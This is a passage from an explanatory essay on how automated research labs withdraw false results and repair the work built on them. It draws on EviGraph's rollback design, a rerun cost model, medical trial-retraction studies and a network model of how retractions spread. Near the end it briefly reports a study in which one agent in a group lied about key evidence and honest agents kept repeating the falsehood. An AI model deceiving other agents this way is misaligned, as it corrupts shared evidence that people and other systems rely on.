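The system saves a checkpoint after each repair. When it has finished a group, it inspects the graph again. The repair counts as a failure if there are more weak nodes than before, or if a chain of evidence that used to be valid no longer is. The system then goes back to whichever checkpoint has the fewest weak nodes while keeping all the old valid chains. If no checkpoint improves on the original graph, it restores the original.

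In one project on classifying short texts, the recorded gap was that existing systems add needlessly complicated classifiers on top of a language model. The hypothesis was instead about attention patterns inside the model. The experiment had run without trouble, so a system that only checked for finished stages would have continued. EviGraph marked the hypothesis as weak and regenerated it, along with the experiment, the finding and the claim. The first repair worked, so this example did not use the rollback.

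The discarded finding may well have been true. A person might have kept the experiment and rewritten the gap to match it, but EviGraph doesn't allow ordinary repairs to change the problem or the gap. Its planner also has instructions to regenerate every dependent, even one that still looks plausible.

Ren and colleagues compared the system with AutoResearchClaw, described earlier, and with NanoResearch, another automated research system. All three used the same language model.

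| Measure | EviGraph | AutoResearchClaw | NanoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score on 25 machine-learning topics | 86.5% | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| Claims in the paper that the run supported | 37.9% | 27% | 14.4% |
| Reported values that matched the run's records | 87.7% | 53% | 96.2% |
| Keeping to the assigned task, on a second set of 20 tasks | 6.6 | 4.25 | 8.8 |

EviGraph's overall lead is large, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the repairs. The system also screens hypotheses with small pilot experiments, and Ren and colleagues didn't test it with parts removed. They argue that the parts are too closely connected for such a test to mean much.

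The second row is the most troubling. EviGraph is supposed to release a paper only when valid evidence supports every claim, yet an outside check could trace only 38% of the claims. Ren and colleagues explain that the check used a language model to extract claims, including vague and implicit ones that are hard to trace. That may account for much of the gap, but EviGraph's inspector may also accept evidence that a stricter one would reject.

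Before using the rollback for withdrawals, a laboratory would have to change it so that the freeze stays in place until a repair succeeds. When a repair fails, EviGraph restores an older graph that still contains the weak node. This does no harm there because the system won't write a paper from that graph. But if a reviewer has rejected a result that other agents can read, restoring the older version makes the false result available to them again.

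### Discarding too much or too little

Regenerating everything downstream of a withdrawn result covers all the work recorded as depending on it. It also discards work that had other support, as the ledger's developers found when they tested a rule reconstructed from EviGraph.

Whether this matters depends mostly on what a rerun costs. Let $q$ be the chance that a dependent no longer holds, $H$ the harm if it is false and stays in use, and $R$ the cost of redoing it. A rerun is worthwhile when

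$$qH > R.$$

At the April 2026 study's rate of $22 per agent-hour, repeating a two-hour experiment costs $44. If one in five dependent results no longer holds, a rerun is worth its cost when a false result would do more than $220 of harm. Carefully checking which of these experiments need repeating could cost more than repeating them all. For a model that cost $20,000 to train, the threshold is $100,000, and having a person spend a few hours checking whether the model really depends on the withdrawn result would cost little by comparison.

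Discarding too much wastes money, and it can also replace work that a person has checked with work that nobody has. This happens because an agent's replacement for a discarded claim is a new unreviewed result. People may also put off a withdrawal if they expect it to mean losing a week of their colleagues' experiments.

Discarding too little can be worse, because after a withdrawal people tend to assume that the remaining claims have been checked. New work can then build on a surviving false claim with less scrutiny than the claim received before. *NAQD Env* (2026) benchmarks whether language agents can withdraw claims selectively. It gives them explicit dependencies, which makes the task easier than it would be in most laboratories.

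### Retracted trials in medicine

Medicine has the best data on how much later work no longer holds once a result is withdrawn. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis within it pools their numbers into one estimate. When a journal retracts a trial, anyone with the original numbers can remove it and recalculate the estimate.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated thousands of meta-analysis estimates without the retracted trials, as part of a project called VITALITY. They found 1,330 retracted trials, 312 of which had entered 4,095 meta-analyses in 847 systematic reviews, or about 13 meta-analyses per trial. They recalculated the 3,902 estimates that they could first reproduce exactly.

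| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The effect changed direction | 8.4% |
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Either of these | 20.6% |
| Both of these | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

So about four in five kept both their direction and their significance. CRESS's *retracted studies impact*, a French research centre's summary of another 2025 study, reports similar results for 166 meta-analyses from leading medical journals. 96% of the new estimates stayed within the original margins of error, and 11% changed in significance. But in 14% of the reviews, the findings in the abstract would have changed in a way that matters to doctors.

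Discarding every meta-analysis that includes a retracted trial would therefore throw out a lot of sound work. The share of sound work would probably be different for research agents. Retracted trials made up only a sixth of the studies in the typical meta-analysis, so most of the support remained, and Xu and colleagues found that excluding them had larger effects when there were fewer studies. An experiment that builds on one forum post has no other studies to support it.

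Xu and colleagues identified 68 reviews in which removing the retracted trials would substantially change a conclusion. They found that 157 clinical guideline documents had cited those reviews, though some did not use the distorted results. One review compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by the number of mature follicles they produced. Its four trials together showed no clear difference, but without the retracted one, letrozole had a small, clear advantage. A 2019 guideline that drew on this review advised against letrozole's class of drugs on the ground that they had no advantage over clomiphene. The advice may still be right, since follicle counts are only one measure of success.

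Few of these reviews are ever corrected. A 2022 study examined 587 reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. Among those that had pooled a trial before its retraction, 9 of 196 reviews and 2 of 43 guidelines later issued a correction or a retraction, about 5% of each. Another 127 had used an already retracted trial without any caution, and none issued a correction. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, also put the share that corrected themselves at 5%, but they credit a trial by Alison Avenell's team that measured something else.

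Leading journals do somewhat better. According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, 11 of 61 affected reviews (18%) in the 25 most cited medical journals had been corrected or retracted.

Delay explains part of this. In the VITALITY data, half of the retractions came more than 21 months after the trial was published, by which time many reviews were finished. Yet 38% of the affected reviews were published after a trial they included had been retracted, so their authors could have found the retraction.

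### Why many people never hear about a retraction

Scott Reuben, an American anaesthesiologist, fabricated data in at least 21 articles on pain relief, which journals retracted. Four years after his conviction for fraud, other researchers still regularly cited about half of them, and only a quarter of the citing articles clearly mentioned the retraction. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites an analysis of retracted biomedical papers in which more than 94% of citations made after the retraction didn't mention it.

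LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2020) show in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* that false findings can persist even when no one is stubborn or careless. In their model, everyone who hears about a retraction believes it.

Each person in the model is in one of three states: they haven't heard of the finding, they believe it, or they know about the retraction. In every round, two connected people meet at random. A believer always passes the finding on to someone who hasn't heard of it. A person who knows about the retraction passes that news on only to a believer, because it means little to someone who never heard of the finding.

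If people keep talking about both the finding and its retraction indefinitely, the false belief always dies out, although in a group of 1,000 people about 90% believe it at some point. If people share news only for a limited time, some believers never meet anyone who is still talking about the retraction, and they go on believing the finding for good. The problem is worst when people share news for a moderate time, long enough for the finding to spread but too short for the retraction to catch up.

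The model also has a surprising feature, which is that a later retraction can leave fewer people with the false belief. Suppose everyone in a group of $N$ people can meet everyone else, one person knows about the retraction, and $F$ people believe the finding. The chance that the next meeting passes on the retraction is

$$\frac{2F}{N(N-1)}.$$

With 100 people and a single believer, the chance that a person sharing the retraction meets the believer in a given round is 1 in 4,950. If the other 99 all believe the finding, the chance of meeting a believer is 1 in 50, so a person who shares the retraction for 200 rounds can expect about four such meetings. Each person who learns of the retraction then passes it on too. A retraction issued early, when few people believe the finding, can stop spreading before it reaches any of them.

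LaCroix and colleagues also found that retractions worked better when they came from the source of the false finding, because they could then follow the same paths through the network as the finding had.

None of this is a good argument for waiting. The result about delay measures how many people hold the false belief at the end, not what they do in the meantime. A doctor who treats patients for a year based on a false trial result counts as a success in the model if the retraction eventually reaches them. When people never stop sharing news, a longer delay generally means more people believe the finding at some point.

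### Testing the model on citations

Researchers cannot easily assign journals to retract papers early or late, so *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tested a related prediction. In the model, delaying a retraction helps only because more people hear of the finding in the meantime, so widely known findings should be easier to retract, whatever made them widely known.

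Memon and colleagues matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and field that had the same number of citations up to the retraction. They used the matched papers to estimate what would have happened without a retraction. They then compared citations over the next five years by both the number lost and the percentage lost, because either measure alone can mislead. A famous paper can lose many citations and still keep most of them, while a paper that would have received only one more citation can easily lose 100%.

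Papers that had been cited more often before their retraction clearly lost more citations. They also tended to lose a larger share of their citations, but the evidence for this was weaker. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than those with one to eight, while papers in between didn't differ reliably from either group. Papers with no earlier citations didn't fit the pattern.

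Papers with more citations also attracted more attention when journals retracted them. In a sample of 3,271 retracted papers, each earlier citation was associated with about 0.2 extra mentions in news, social media and similar sources in the year around the retraction. The time between publication and retraction had no significant effect on attention after accounting for citations and other factors. This fits the model, in which delay has no effect of its own, but it is not direct evidence that waiting helps.

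Memon and colleagues list several other reasons for caution. Flawed papers may differ from their matches in ways that would have reduced their citations anyway. The citation counts also include citations that warn about a retraction, not just those that rely on the paper.

### Agents that share a complete record

LaCroix and colleagues' model suits claims that people adopt without much thought, so it fits an agent that copies code from a forum fairly well. But the model assumes that a retraction has to pass from one person to the next. With a complete dependency record, a program can look up all the work that relies on the retracted result and mark it at once, including work whose authors never heard of that result.

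Without that assumption, delay has no advantage. A withdrawal no longer depends on anyone finding it interesting enough to pass on, so a widely used false result is no easier to withdraw than an obscure one. The widely used result does have more results that depend on it and need repair, and their number grows with the delay.

LaCroix and colleagues suggest something similar for human science. They would add a central communicator, such as a journal or a search engine, that reaches a large part of the community and never stops sharing the retraction.

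In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested a program called RetractoBot, which in early 2024 sent nearly 247,000 emails to authors who had cited any of about 8,000 retracted articles. Over the follow-up year, the retracted articles received new citations at almost the same rate as another 8,000 whose citing authors got no email. Of the authors who answered a survey question, 81% hadn't known about any of the retractions.

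The trial is an imperfect test of a central communicator, because the emails went to people who had already cited an article, and many of the new citations may have come from others. A smaller trial, *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines* by Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, followed the notified authors. The researchers contacted authors, and in some cases the journal's editor, about 86 reviews and guidelines that had cited retracted trials. About half of these publications had findings that would probably change without the retracted trials. Authors or editors replied about 44 of the 86, and a year later only nine publications had been corrected. Writing to three authors instead of one brought more replies but no more corrections.

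The model also assumes that anyone who hears of a retraction corrects their belief. Avenell and colleagues reached the right people, but most of them left the published work unchanged. Repairing a review takes effort and earns little credit. A laboratory that runs its own agents doesn't have to persuade them. It can block a file, mark a claim as unsupported, or put a rerun at the front of the queue. Its advantage over human science therefore comes from controlling the work that depends on a result, as well as knowing where that work is.

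False results can still spread by contact, even if withdrawals no longer need to. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), groups of agents pooled what each of them knew, and one agent with key evidence lied about it. Honest agents could keep repeating the false evidence after the liar had left. Similarly, an agent that has read a faulty post may mention its result in a later summary without citing the post, so the record will have no link to follow. The old model still applies to these uncited copies, so the laboratory should permanently attach the withdrawal to the original post, where any agent that returns to the source will see it.

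### What withdrawal can't undo

A model that has learned from a false result keeps it after the laboratory deletes the file. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three major models offline and found that they could rarely report that an article had been retracted, even a famous one. A model with web search can check for a retraction, but it may not run the search. It may also use the finding without being able to identify the article it came from, in which case it can't look up the article's status.

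If the laboratory retrains the model without the false result, it must also retrain, in order, any models that the old one helped to train, which takes much longer than a chain of two-hour experiments. Somebody also has to decide what to do about the code and data the old model produced while it was in use.

Public releases are beyond the laboratory's control, like the email to the partner company. Even corrections to famous results can fail. Prescrire reports that a retracted paper on hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin for covid-19 has nearly 3,200 citations, making it the second most cited retracted article.

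Plans are the hardest to repair, because a result can shape them without appearing in any record. *DeepRewind* (2026) describes a research agent that tries to address this problem. The agent stores its claims, assumptions and plans in a graph. When new evidence undermines one of these, it can roll back the plans that depended on it. Before each commitment, the agent also predicts how far that commitment will narrow its options and how hard it will be to reverse.

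This works for plans that an agent made and wrote down. In the overnight case, the researcher can put the rival method back on the list because an agent recorded the decision to drop it. But another agent might have been about to propose a better filter when it read the post at midnight and moved on to something else, leaving no record of the idea. The researcher could ask all the agents to redo their plans from the corrected log, and one of them might come up with the idea again.
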